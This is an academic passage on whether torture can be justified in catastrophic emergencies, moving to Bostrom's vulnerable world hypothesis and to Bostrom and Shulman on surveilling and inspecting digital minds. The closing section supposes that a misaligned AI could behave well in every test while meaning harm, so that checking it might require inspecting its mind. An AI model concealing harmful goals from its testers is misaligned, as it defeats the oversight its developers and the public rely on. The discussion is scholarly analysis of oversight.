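A harder objection is that the bad consequences of torture can be outweighed by the worse consequences of refusing to torture. Suppose that only one alarm in a thousand is genuine, but that torture in the genuine case would save a million lives. Officials who tortured someone at every alarm would torture 999 people for nothing for each genuine alarm, yet they would still save an average of a thousand lives per victim. *Torture and Positive Law* (Waldron, 2004) quotes the legal scholar Seth Kreimer, who similarly noticed that even a small improvement in the chance of avoiding a nuclear or biological holocaust could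 seem to outweigh almost any harm to a single person.

Kreimer regards this as a reason to distrust the arithmetic, since it could justify almost anything if the feared harm were large enough. Defenders of the ban can also dispute the numbers. Torture may produce false leads that waste the time needed to find the bomb, or make enemies who plant more bombs. Mayerfeld gives the example of Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who falsely said under torture that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in weapons of mass destruction. His statement helped the American government argue for invading Iraq. These are good reasons to expect torture to do more harm than good in ordinary counter-terrorism. When the threat is to everyone, defenders of the ban need much stronger reasons, because they must show either that torture would not reduce the danger at all or that some rights are not open to this kind of calculation.

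The argument so far concerns only what governments should authorise. McMahan accepts it as an argument about the law but thinks that an individual might still be justified in breaking the law. Mayerfeld tries to extend the argument to individual morality. He argues that if many people believe morality sometimes requires torture, officials will treat an absolute legal ban as one they ought to break. He cites a retired American general, James Marks, who told CNN that torture should be illegal as a policy but that he would stab a prisoner in the thigh "in a heartbeat" to save a life.

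The general's answer shows how a moral exception can weaken a legal ban. But the danger of teaching that torture is sometimes right does not prove that it is always wrong, since a true belief can be dangerous to spread. Mayerfeld's stronger point is that individuals misjudge emergencies as badly as institutions do, because fear, anger and racism affect their judgment too. That gives a private person a reason never to trust herself with the exception, though again only if she is likely to be wrong.

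### The ban supports other laws

Waldron was responding to the abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib and to memoranda in which American government lawyers tried to narrow the legal meaning of torture. He wanted to explain why narrowing it seemed worse than ordinary changes to the law, such as a new speed limit or age of majority, which shock no one. He argued that the ban on torture is a "legal archetype", a rule that stands for the purpose of a much larger body of law. In this case the purpose is to break the link between law and brutality.

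Waldron uses the example of a chair to explain the kind of brutality he means. An interrogator who doesn't offer a suspect a comfortable seat may have done nothing wrong. But if he picks a chair because the pain of sitting in it will break the suspect's will, he is already on a scale that ends in torture, and Waldron doubts that any official has a legitimate reason to be on it.

Other law can depend on the ban on torture. In *Rochin v. California* (1952), police had a doctor pump a suspect's stomach to recover drugs he had swallowed. The United States Supreme Court threw out the conviction and compared the police methods to the rack and the screw. That comparison works only if everyone agrees that the rack is never allowed. If judges could have issued torture warrants, a lawyer for the police could have answered that even the rack was sometimes legal.

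The argument's premises are that legal rules depend on one another in this way and that an open exception to the torture ban would weaken the rules that depend on it. Because both premises are about the legal system, the argument gives officials and legislators a reason never to authorise torture. It has little bearing on a private person who tortures a kidnapper in a cellar, knowing that she will go to prison for it.

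The sociologist Steven Lukes argues in *Liberal democratic torture* that a democracy can judge politicians after they do wrong for good reasons, accepting some of these acts and punishing others, but that torture cannot be made accountable in this way. He thinks a liberal democracy that publicly recognised the practice would undermine itself. Drawing on Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, he argues that respect for the individual has become something like a shared religion in such societies, and that violating its core threatens a kind of "moral disintegration". He concludes that a liberal democracy must refuse to weigh the benefits of torture against its harms.

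A critic can reply that a legal order exists for the sake of the people who live under it, and that its rules protect no one if they are all dead. Lukes's refusal to weigh costs and benefits does not fully answer this objection, because the moral disintegration he fears is itself a cost, which the critic can add to the others. In 1949, during work on what became the European Convention on Human Rights, a British delegate named Mr Cocks proposed a declaration that "it would be better even for society to perish" than to permit torture. According to Waldron, the other delegates applauded but thought the declaration did not belong in their report.

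Waldron is sympathetic to Cocks but candid about how hard it is to defend him. Philosophy does not seem to have the resources to support a true absolute, he writes, because even good accounts of why torture is wrong in itself start to wobble under enough pressure. In a later paper that Opinio Juris summarises, he considers five ways in which an absolutist might respond to mounting stakes, and finds none of them conclusive:

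1. God commanded the rule and will take care of the consequences.
2. The people who created the emergency are responsible for the deaths.
3. Anything gained by torture is tainted.
4. The rule works like a rule of a game, which players follow without asking each time whether it serves the game's purpose.
5. The rule is nearly absolute but gives way above some very high level of harm, a view called threshold deontology.

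The first reply depends on religious faith. The second explains why the terrorist is to blame, but a rescuer who could have saved a city may still wonder why the terrorist's guilt determines what she should do. It is also hard to tell a child who survived that her life is tainted. The comparison with games is more promising as an account of how officials should think day to day, though players abandon a game in an emergency. Threshold deontology keeps the rule in ordinary cases but gives up the claim that it is absolute.

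In *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, Mendus (2012) argues that Waldron's case for absolutism either depends on religious conviction or supports only rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever rules have the best overall consequences. This is a serious objection because a rule utilitarian has no reason to keep a rule that would do more harm than good. In *Desanctification of Law and the Problem of Absolutes*, Waldron (2022) still treats the problem as unresolved and argues that it affects morality as much as law. The archetype argument remains a good explanation of why a legal system should be extremely reluctant to make an exception, but it does not show that a society should let itself be destroyed rather than make one.

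### The act itself is specially wrong

All the arguments so far would be much weaker if one person could torture another in complete secrecy, with certain knowledge and no effect on any institution. Some philosophers think such torture would still be seriously wrong because of what the torturer does to the victim.

Shue argued that torture is wrong because it is an attack on someone who is defenceless. Even in war, a soldier who may kill an enemy in battle may not kill him after he has surrendered. A torture victim is in the same position, since a torturer must first have him completely under control. This explains why torture can be worse than killing someone in a fair fight, even if death is the greater harm. It also helps answer Brugger's comparison between torture and deadly force. Scheppele replies that people care how someone is killed as well as whether he is, which is why they find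 torturing a person to death more horrifying than shooting him.

Defenders of exceptions object that the ticking-bomb captive is not defenceless, because he can stop the torture by talking. Shue had already considered this objection in 1978. He argued that an innocent captive has no way out because he has nothing to reveal, and that a committed one can escape only by betraying what he believes in, which Shue did not think was much of an escape. This answer is convincing for the innocent captive but weaker for the guilty one, because the belief he would have to betray is that a city full of people should die.

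In "What's Wrong with Torture?" (2005), David Sussman argues that torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim's agency, his capacity to direct his own thoughts and actions. Torture uses the victim's own pain and fear to make him want what the torturer wants, and so forces him into "colluding against himself". He is powerless, yet he feels that he is taking part in his own violation. Sussman compares this to rape and calls it a kind of forced betrayal. On his account, ordinary violence, such as a beating that merely injures someone, is a different wrong even if it hurts as much, because it acts on the person from outside.

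Luban emphasises that the torturer has total power over the victim and uses pain to make him feel it. In his view, torture therefore reproduces on the smallest scale the tyranny that liberal politics exists to prevent. This gives Luban a reason to think torture is worse than other political violence and to want a stricter ban on it. Ben Juratowitch, whose defence of the ban Mayerfeld discusses, combines several of these ideas, arguing that torture attacks the victim's autonomy by breaking his will and his dignity by turning him into an instrument of the torturer.

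McMahan's liability view challenges all of these accounts because he thinks a guilty terrorist has made himself liable to torture and is not wronged by it. Mayerfeld answers that nobody can become liable to torture. He adds that the terrorist may sincerely believe he is doing his duty, so our anger should be mixed with pity. He also points out that the people who planned the invasion of Iraq knew it would kill many civilians. If causing such deaths makes someone liable to torture, an Iraqi might have been justified in torturing an American officer to learn which areas to evacuate. A defender of liability could try to distinguish intended deaths from foreseen ones, but Mayerfeld thinks it would be reckless to let anyone's protection from torture depend on such a disputed theory.

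The appeal to pity proves little, because people may use force against sincere attackers too. The Iraq example is more effective, because anyone who accepts liability must either extend it to his own side or explain why not. Still, a consistent opponent could accept that the officer was liable.

Even if torture wrongs the guilty, Bentham could still ask why one such wrong is forbidden when it would prevent a hundred. The usual reply is that a moral prohibition bars each person from an act but does not require her to minimise how often everyone does it. Someone who thinks it wrong to betray a friend, for example, does not conclude that she should betray one to stop two strangers from betraying theirs. This reply explains how torture can be wrong even when it would prevent more torture, but it does not show that the prohibition holds no matter how many victims are at stake. Waldron notes that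 Sussman himself distinguishes between showing that an act is inherently wrong and showing that nobody may ever do it.

These accounts come closest to supporting the claim that torture is always wrong, because they apply even to a single, secret, well-informed act of torture, and the other arguments do not. They establish a very strong moral reason against torture. Defending an absolute ban also requires showing that no catastrophe could ever outweigh that reason, and the argument for this is still missing. The table shows what each argument depends on. It lists the accounts of Shue, Sussman and Luban separately because they differ about pain.

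| Argument | Pain | Defencelessness | Uncertainty | Institutions | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical misleads (Shue, Scheppele, Mayerfeld) | Partly: mistakes are intolerable because torture is so harmful | No | Yes | Partly | A legal ban and a personal rule never to torture |
| Torture is a practice (Luban, Scheppele, Mayerfeld) | Partly: its spread is bad because torture is | No | Partly: officials see emergencies that are not there | Yes | A legal ban |
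| The ban supports other laws (Waldron) | Partly: brutality usually involves pain | Partly: the suspect is in the state's power | No | Yes | A legal ban |
| Torture attacks the defenceless (Shue) | Partly: there must be an assault | Yes | No | No | A strong moral prohibition |
| Torture turns the victim against himself (Sussman) | Yes: pain and fear do the work | Yes | No | No | A strong moral prohibition |
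| Torture is total domination (Luban) | Partly: pain is the means of control | Yes | No | No | A strong moral prohibition |

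## The case for exceptions in extreme emergencies

Defenders of the ban have not shown that torture would be wrong however many lives it saved, and people who favour an exception start from this gap. Some claim only that torture is morally permissible in an extreme emergency, while others also want the law to permit it. Someone can consistently accept the moral claim and reject the legal one. For example, a doctor might think it right to help a particular patient to die and still want the law to forbid euthanasia because she fears what other doctors would do with the permission.

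### One case against a whole theory

Allhoff (2005), in *A Defense of Torture*, argues that if every plausible moral theory permits torture in the pure ticking-bomb case, nobody needs to settle which theory is true. Utilitarians permit it because it prevents far more suffering than it causes. People who believe in rights can permit it to minimize violations of rights. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick rejected violating some people's rights to minimize violations overall, because this can mean sacrificing an innocent person for other people's safety. But the terrorist is not innocent, and Nozick was unsure whether his view of rights held in cases of "catastrophic moral horror".

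Kantians are the holdouts. Kant taught that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and a torturer uses the captive for an end that the captive does not share. Allhoff grants that Kantians must forbid torture even in the pure case, and he uses this against them:

1. If Kantianism is true, torture is wrong in the pure case.
2. Torture is not wrong in the pure case.
3. Therefore Kantianism is false.

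The argument is valid, so a Kantian has to reject the second premise. Allhoff makes that as hard as he can by imagining millions or billions of potential victims and a comparatively minor torture. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about moral theories but not about this case, so when the two conflict, we should reject the theory. He admits he has no further argument for anyone who still disagrees. A Kantian can instead start from the theory and conclude that the torture is wrong. Which inference is better depends on whether one is more confident in the theory or in one's judgment about the case. With billions of lives at stake, most people will probably be more confident in their judgment about the case.

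Even so, the argument refutes only absolutists who think torture is wrong in any possible world. The more cautious absolutists whom Mayerfeld describes make no claim about such cases and can accept the second premise. Allhoff also stresses that the ticking-bomb conditions are sufficient but not necessary for torture to be permissible, so the case does not settle what an interrogator may do when one of the conditions fails, as would usually happen.

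### Self-defence and liability

The pure case also does not show *why* torture would be permissible. In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, McMahan thinks it is a mistake to explain this by the number of lives saved. He changes the example so that the captive has ordered his men to torture one innocent person at an unknown place. The police can learn the location only by torturing the captive more severely than his men will torture their victim. McMahan thinks torturing him could still be permissible, even though it would save only one person and cause more suffering than it prevented.

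He explains this by arguing that the captive is morally liable to the harm, meaning that the captive has forfeited his right against it by his own wrongdoing. Because the captive has made it unavoidable that someone will suffer, it is more just that he be the one. Liability differs from desert in that a person who deserves harm might receive it for its own sake, while a person is liable to harm only if it helps to protect someone or is an unavoidable side effect of doing so.

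Steinhoff (2006) reaches a similar conclusion in *Torture* from the ethics of self-defence. He argues that if a defender may kill a culpable attacker, and death is worse than a limited period of torture, then she may also torture the attacker when nothing else would save the victim.

One answer is that a prisoner in handcuffs has stopped attacking. Steinhoff replies with an example from the philosopher Phillip Montague, in which a doctor who wants a heart patient dead swallows the pacemaker the patient needs. The only way to recover it in time is an operation that will kill the doctor. The doctor has finished his attack, yet Montague and Steinhoff think he should die rather than the patient, because it is his fault that one of them must. A kidnapper who has buried a child alive is in much the same position. According to Fried's review of Steinhoff's 2013 book, both titled *On the Ethics of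 Torture*, Steinhoff now adds that the kidnapper is still attacking the child as long as he refuses to reveal where she is.

Shue objected that torture is an assault on the defenceless. Steinhoff points out that the laws of war allow an army to shell enemy trenches from beyond the range of the defenders' guns, even though the soldiers there cannot fight back. Shue has since told Steinhoff that he now relies less on the comparison with war. But unlike a torturer, the gunners are not trying to use anyone, and neither is an air force that shoots down a hijacker. McMahan accepts that using people is generally harder to justify than stopping them. He argues that attackers can still make themselves liable to being used, since otherwise a bomber would gain immunity as soon as he had finished hiding his bomb. His reply is persuasive, at least where the bomber's guilt is certain.

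The comparison with killing is weaker. Steinhoff imagines a dictator who makes a prisoner choose between killing one of ten other prisoners and torturing one of them for two hours. If the prisoner refuses to choose, all ten will die. The ten would surely want him to choose torture. Their preference shows which harm they fear more, but not which act is harder to justify. Many convicts might prefer a flogging to ten years in prison, but a state that imprisons people can still have good reasons never to flog them.

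Steinhoff has a better answer to Sussman, who thinks torture is wrong in a special way because it turns the victim's fear and pain against him. An armed robber does something similar when he frightens a man into handing over his wallet, and few people think armed robbery is worse than killing. If Sussman is right that torture is harder to justify than killing, the reason must be how much control the torturer has over the victim, or something else about torture.

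Both philosophers also deny that an interrogator needs to be certain. Bodyguards who see a man aim a gun at a head of state cannot know that the gun is real, but they are allowed to shoot him. Steinhoff imagines a gun that causes an attacker agony with every shot but has only a one-in-a-million chance of stopping him in time, and he thinks the defender is allowed to fire it. That example addresses doubt about whether the torture will work, but not doubt about whether the captive is guilty.

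McMahan is more careful about that second kind of doubt. Suppose the police torture a man they wrongly take for a terrorist. In another case, they torture a known terrorist leader about an attack that turns out not to exist. The torture prevents nothing in either case, so neither man was liable to it. But the first man suffers a far graver wrong, while the second is solely to blame for the suspicion that there was a plot.

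Steinhoff would go further than McMahan. He thinks a man who falsely boasts of planting a bomb is liable to torture, and that a member of a terrorist group may be liable even if he does not know where the bomb is. This makes the exception much wider than the ticking-bomb case suggests. Fried adds that in wartime the captives with life-saving information could include field officers, political leaders and scientists who know about weapons systems. Steinhoff's assurance that justified torture would be very rare is plausible for kidnappings in a peaceful country but not for a war.

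### Threshold deontology

Liability cannot justify torturing an innocent person. A defender of such torture in an emergency has to argue that it is the lesser evil, meaning that the victim keeps the right not to be tortured but the stakes override it. McMahan distinguishes this from consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. A consequentialist could torture one innocent person for 100 minutes to spare someone else 101 minutes of the same torture. A lesser-evil justification requires a much bigger difference, because the victim's right itself counts against the torture.

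The legal philosopher Michael Moore argued in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989) that the difference could be big enough. The article discusses an official Israeli report that had largely defended the interrogation methods of Israel's security service. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes Moore's position, which is the standard example of threshold deontology. To state it as a rule, let *H* be the number of innocent people whom torture would save from death or torture, and let *T* be the threshold.

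- If *H* is less than *T*, torturing an innocent person is wrong, even if it would do more good than harm.
- If *H* is at least *T*, torturing that person is permissible and perhaps required.

Moore would not torture one innocent person to save two or three others. Once the number is large enough, he lets consequences decide.

Alexander objects that any choice of the threshold *T* is arbitrary. If *T* is a thousand, why not nine hundred or two thousand? In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) explains Alexander's underlying worry that deontologists add thresholds only to escape embarrassing counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports a threshold.

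The rule also has odd results below the threshold. Suppose *T* is a thousand and a bomb threatens 999 people. The police may not torture an innocent man who knows where it is, but they may if one more passenger walks into the station. They could even send someone in to make up the number, then torture the man and save all thousand. Or suppose two bombs threaten 600 people each, and a different innocent person knows the location of each one. If the police must judge each act of torture separately, they have to let 1,200 people die, although they would be allowed to torture someone to save a thousand from a single bomb.

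Hurd replies that whether thresholds are arbitrary depends on a more basic question about how to understand deontology. If a moral prohibition is a reason of great but limited weight, there must be some point at which other reasons outweigh it, and *T* is that point. If a prohibition instead makes consequences irrelevant, a threshold that makes them relevant again seems arbitrary. A deontologist who takes the first view can explain *T*, but she also has to explain how she differs from a consequentialist who counts torture as a very bad outcome. One difference is that she can still refuse to torture one person to prevent two others from being tortured.

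The lack of an exact number is less of a problem if *T* is vague, as baldness is. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, yet some men are clearly bald. *T* could likewise have clear cases on both sides and a disputed range between them, so that a single extra passenger would not change the verdict. The trick of sending someone into the station also fails if people whom the police endanger on purpose do not count towards *T*, but *H* is then no longer a simple count of the people in danger.

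Another option is to let *T* rise with the seriousness of the act, so that officials need a stronger reason to torture ten people than to torture one. A fixed ratio is too crude for this. If justifying one killing required saving a thousand lives, nobody could justify killing ten million people to save the rest of humanity, because that would require saving ten billion people, more than are alive. A threshold deontologist who uses a sliding scale must therefore explain how the ratio changes as the numbers grow.

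A threshold could also permit torturing innocent people, which most defenders of torture would rather not discuss. Steinhoff, who calls himself a threshold deontologist, accepts that torturing an innocent child could be right if a sadistic soldier would otherwise execute the child. Fried asks whether the police could then torture a terrorist's child in front of him. Steinhoff answers that there is no evidence this would work better than torturing the terrorist. Fried considers this an evasion because the terrorist might have a rare condition that prevents him from feeling pain, and because Steinhoff uses stranger hypotheticals when they support his own argument. Fried is right that a threshold deontologist cannot rule out torturing the child in principle. The deontologist can only say that *T* would be extremely high and that other methods must be tried first.

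### Warrants, the necessity defence and official disobedience

McMahan thinks torture can be morally required, but that the law should still forbid it in every case except where the person being tortured freely consents. Torturers have almost always hurt innocent people for unjust ends, so he thinks deterring them matters far more than giving a legal privilege to the rare interrogator who is in the right. Other writers want the law to make some allowance for that interrogator, but they disagree about who should decide and when.

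Suppose that at noon a police chief arrests a member of an armed group. The group has announced that a bomb will explode in the city at six o'clock, and the city is too large to search or evacuate by then. The chief has found bomb-making equipment in the man's flat. She believes, but is not certain, that he knows where the bomb is, and he will not talk.

Alan Dershowitz would require officials to get a warrant from a judge before torturing anyone. He thinks that officials already torture in secret, and that requiring a warrant would make torture rarer, milder and more accountable. Steinhoff quotes his comparison with wiretapping. In the early 1960s the American attorney general could authorise national-security wiretaps without a judge, and the Kennedy administration tapped Martin Luther King's telephones. Dershowitz believes that no judge today would approve such a weak request.

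Steinhoff replies that Dershowitz has made the wrong comparison. The wiretapping example may show that officials wiretap less when they need a warrant than when they can authorise it themselves. But torture is already illegal, so the question is whether there would be less of it under warrants than under a complete ban. European history gives some reason to doubt that there would be. Steinhoff cites the legal historian John Langbein, who found that Continental courts made torture a regular part of criminal procedure and used it extensively. English courts never did, and Langbein knew of only eighty-one cases in which the English authorities used it.

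The police chief's request would also fail to meet one of Dershowitz's own safeguards. He suggests that the law might allow non-lethal torture only for convicted terrorists who know about future massive attacks and still refuse to talk after receiving immunity. The man in her cells has not been tried. If the judge drops the requirement of a conviction because time is short, he has to rely mostly on her word, as Scheppele warned. If he refuses the warrant, she may torture the man anyway and say that the judge did not understand the danger.

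With a necessity defence, the chief makes the decision herself and a criminal court reviews it afterwards. Some legal systems distinguish between necessity as a *justification*, which makes her act lawful, and as an *excuse*, which means she acted wrongly but does not deserve punishment. German law has separate provisions for the two, although the Frankfurt court refused to let Daschner rely on either. Israel has allowed interrogators to raise the defence.

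In his 2006 article, Steinhoff favours an excuse in some circumstances. According to Fried, Steinhoff's later book argues for making torture legal under necessity laws, but without warrants or other institutions to administer it. McMahan has no firm view, but he leans against a full necessity defence because it would give hope to people who torture without good reason. He suggests that a justified torturer should perhaps expect no more than an excuse or a lighter sentence. Moore adds in a note that necessity does not cover moral mistakes, so an interrogator who sincerely believes that long-term benefits justify torturing an innocent child has no defence.

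The legal scholar Oren Gross prefers what he calls "official disobedience". The legal ban stays absolute, and the chief has no guarantee of leniency. If she is convinced that only torture will prevent a catastrophe, she may decide to break the law, but she must then openly admit what she did and submit to the public's judgment. Prosecutors might decline to charge her, a jury might acquit her, or the head of state might pardon her, but she might also go to prison. Fried similarly writes that people who violate so basic a norm should seek pardon afterwards, never permission in advance. The judge Richard Posner, as *Heaven* reports, would also keep an outright ban, but with exceptions that officials do not acknowledge, which gives up the openness that makes Gross's proposal accountable.

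| | Torture warrant | Necessity defence | Official disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to torture | The judge, on the chief's evidence | The chief | The chief |
| When someone else reviews the decision | Before the torture, within hours | At her trial, months later | After she discloses it |
| What happens to the chief if she was right | Nothing, because she acted lawfully | She should go free, if the defence covers torture | She depends on public forgiveness |
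| What happens to the chief if the man knew nothing | Probably nothing, if she was honest with the judge | She goes free only if the court accepts her mistake | She will probably face punishment |
| Who suffers from wrongful torture | The man | The man | The man |
| Who suffers from a wrongful refusal to torture | The people near the bomb | The people near the bomb | The people near the bomb |

If the chief is mistaken, no legal arrangement can spare the man the pain. The arrangements differ in how much of the risk she shares with him. A warrant removes most of her risk, which may encourage her to ask for one on weak evidence. Under official disobedience she has a strong incentive to be sure, because she could go to prison even if she is right. But a chief who cares too much about her own freedom might let the bomb explode. A jury could also forgive her because it hated the victim rather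 than because the emergency was real.

Gross's proposal fits best with McMahan's combination of views, because under it an act of torture can be morally justified, but no official is told in advance that the law will approve. Its weakness is that it depends on officials being willing to confess. Daschner recorded his order in the police file, but a torturer who expects punishment has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

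### What a threat to all of humanity changes

The threshold argument is strongest when the threat is existential. Alexander can ask why *T* should be a thousand rather than two thousand, but a threshold deontologist does not need an exact answer when everyone alive is in danger. If *T* exists at all, the death of humanity is surely above it. She must still say whether a small chance of that outcome is enough to cross the threshold, which depends on how she treats uncertain evidence.

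Steinhoff's own example of extinction shows the same shift. He imagines that a maniac or an alien race will exterminate humanity unless people torture one particularly bad man, such as the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, for an hour or a day. He thinks it would be irrational and immoral to refuse. But Amin has not caused the threat, so Steinhoff classifies the torture as self-preservation rather than self-defence. The argument about culpable attackers therefore doesn't apply, and the justification must rest entirely on the size of the catastrophe.

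The number of lives at stake adds little to the argument from liability, since McMahan would allow the torture of a guilty captive to save even one innocent person. It matters more when someone is only partly responsible. McMahan describes a person whose slight responsibility for a disaster makes him liable to 80 units of suffering, when preventing it would require 100. The remaining 20 could be justified as the lesser evil, and this is easier to argue if the disaster would kill everyone.

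If a weapon is still being designed, a judge might have weeks, rather than an afternoon, to examine the evidence for a warrant. But a judge told that everyone may die will find it hard to refuse, even if the evidence is thin, so the warrant may provide little protection when the claims are most extreme. McMahan defends an absolute legal ban by comparing the many people it protects with the few cases in which torture would be right, but a single case involving all of humanity could change the result.

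He could answer that officials would hardly need legal permission in such a case. Someone who believes that humanity is about to die is unlikely to be deterred by the threat of prison, and Steinhoff expects officials to break the ban when the stakes are high enough. A legal exception would then mostly influence officials who were less sure. That supports Gross's approach over a warrant, although it does little to protect a suspect whose interrogator is certain but mistaken.

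An innocent suspect is not morally liable to harm, however large the threat. An authority that wanted to act against someone who might be innocent would have to argue that doing so was the lesser evil, and the more serious the wrong it proposed to do to him, the greater the danger it would need to show.

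## The case for inspecting minds to prevent catastrophe

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that technology could create a danger large enough to override ordinary rights. Bostrom argues for watching what people do, not for reading what they think, so defending mind inspection on his grounds requires a further argument. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), by Bostrom and Shulman, provides part of that argument.

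### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Turning the idea into a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them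 why, which would have spread the idea. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries after a few cities were destroyed, and enforced the ban with informants, house raids and executions on the spot.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He thinks the world is in this condition now. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom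 he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He sets the bar well below existential catastrophe because he wants to know when a threat is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thinks something less than extinction would be. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

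The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) makes a more extreme forecast. Almost every advance so far has made technology more powerful and efficient while leaving it open to misuse. If this continues long enough, he argues, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. His forecast is less convincing if defences improve as fast as weapons. Bostrom allows for this, since he no longer counts a world as vulnerable once it can afford protection against the dangerous technology, but he notes that adequate protection against nuclear weapons may never exist.

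### Why some technologies would require preventive policing

Bostrom's argument for surveillance starts from a case like easy nukes:

1. Someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and the knowledge spreads.
2. The materials are everywhere, so nobody can quickly take them out of circulation.
3. More than one person in a million would plausibly use the method whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000.
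4. If each of them destroyed a city, civilization could not survive, so catching them afterwards would be too late.
5. States therefore have to intercept people as they begin to prepare, which means watching everyone closely enough to notice.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else would work. One alternative is to reduce the number of people who want to cause destruction, but Bostrom estimates that halving it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is small because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to 100,000, with each of the five tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is a change of less than a third of one step, so it lowers the chance of devastation by about six percentage points.

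To illustrate how much surveillance might be necessary, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

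Governments without such a system might instead lock up anyone who seemed to have a greater than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Bostrom predicts, without recommending it, that after the loss of a few great cities the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The ticking-bomb case, by contrast, involves a single captive who is guilty.

He also thinks states might have to build the system before they know they need it. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to kill millions. Since nobody could set up worldwide surveillance in a few days, he suggests developing the capacity in advance without fully using it.

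Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to find people with unpopular beliefs. People who thought that everything they said was on the record might stop saying anything daring. He accepts that even a system on standby would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism". He concludes only that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger surveillance, and does not claim that it outweighs the reasons against. This reason applies only to acts that almost everyone condemns, not to everything a government might want to suppress.

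All of this is about human attackers. The table shows how his reasons for rejecting the alternatives change when the possible attacker is a digital mind.

| Measure | Why Bostrom thinks it is not enough for humans | What changes for a digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Halt research | A general halt is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe | A mind can do some research without a laboratory that anyone could close |
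| Change motives | One destructive person may be enough, and no programme reaches everyone | Developers may be able to choose a mind's motives |
| Keep the method secret | Other people will rediscover it | A very capable mind may rediscover it alone |
| Restrict materials | This fails if the materials are everywhere | This works if the mind needs a factory, but not if the weapon is software |
| Deter attackers | Some people do not care whether the police catch them | A mind with many copies may not care about losing one |
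| Watch for preparations | This is the measure he thinks could work | There may be little to see until the design is finished |

Choosing a mind's motives is the most promising alternative to inspection. Bostrom rejects it for humans because nobody can remake human nature across the whole world, but he and Shulman expect that engineering and inspecting the motives of AIs will eventually produce highly reliable agents. They do not think it is generally wrong to design a mind with particular motives. If every developer could reliably give digital minds safe motives, none of those minds would belong to the apocalyptic residual, and nobody would need to search their thoughts for weapons. But developers would have to check that they had succeeded. A mind that meant harm might behave well in every test, so the check could itself require inspecting the mind.

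### Adapting freedom of thought

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman "very tentatively" put forward a long list of short claims about how humans and digital minds might live together. They think that people who create AIs with moral status must consider the AIs' welfare. They also suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of, though beings with equal status may still need different treatment.

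One of their examples is freedom of thought, which they believe needs to be adapted for AIs with superhuman abilities. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict billionaires' and corporations' freedom of speech. The idea seems to be that a right designed for people of roughly equal power can become dangerous when someone far more powerful has it.

The comparison with campaign finance law is not enough to justify inspecting minds. Freedom of speech is a qualified right, so the law can limit political spending, but freedom of thought allows no such limits. Campaign finance laws also regulate what a billionaire does with his money and leave him free to think whatever he likes about the election. A closer comparison would be a law that let officials read billionaires' minds because their plans affect so many people, and hardly anyone would accept that. Someone could reply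 that no billionaire can think up a weapon that kills everyone, but the argument would then depend on the danger rather than the comparison.

Bostrom and Shulman argue more broadly that if much of the population lives inside computers, society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including privately owned machines. One reason is to protect the digital minds, because an owner could secretly imprison, copy or kill one. They suggest something like child protection services, and an inspector that forgets what it saw. Another reason is everyone else's safety. They write that misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with those their developers intended, "may need to be closely surveilled" during some dangerous phases, as may AIs with criminal intentions.

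They also think misaligned AIs may be owed compensation, perhaps after the danger has passed, for restrictions imposed for public safety. Compensation fits a lesser-evil justification well, because an authority that compensates a mind for inspecting it admits that the mind had a claim against the inspection.

### Harm within private thought

Human law protects thought partly because thoughts affect nobody else until the thinker speaks or acts. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that this would be true of every AI, because an advanced AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them there. They call this "mind crime" and conclude that regulators may need to monitor and restrict harms entirely within an AI's private thought.

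The idea depends on Bostrom and Shulman's view that the right kind of computation produces conscious experience whatever hardware it runs on. A mind that imagined a person in enough detail would carry out the computation that makes a person conscious, and if the imagined person were in agony, the agony would be real. A novelist who imagines a murder does not create a conscious victim. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness takes significant computation, and a human brain presumably has too little to spare for a second mind. They similarly distinguish a digital actor who merely plays a suffering character from one whose "method acting" creates a character that really suffers.

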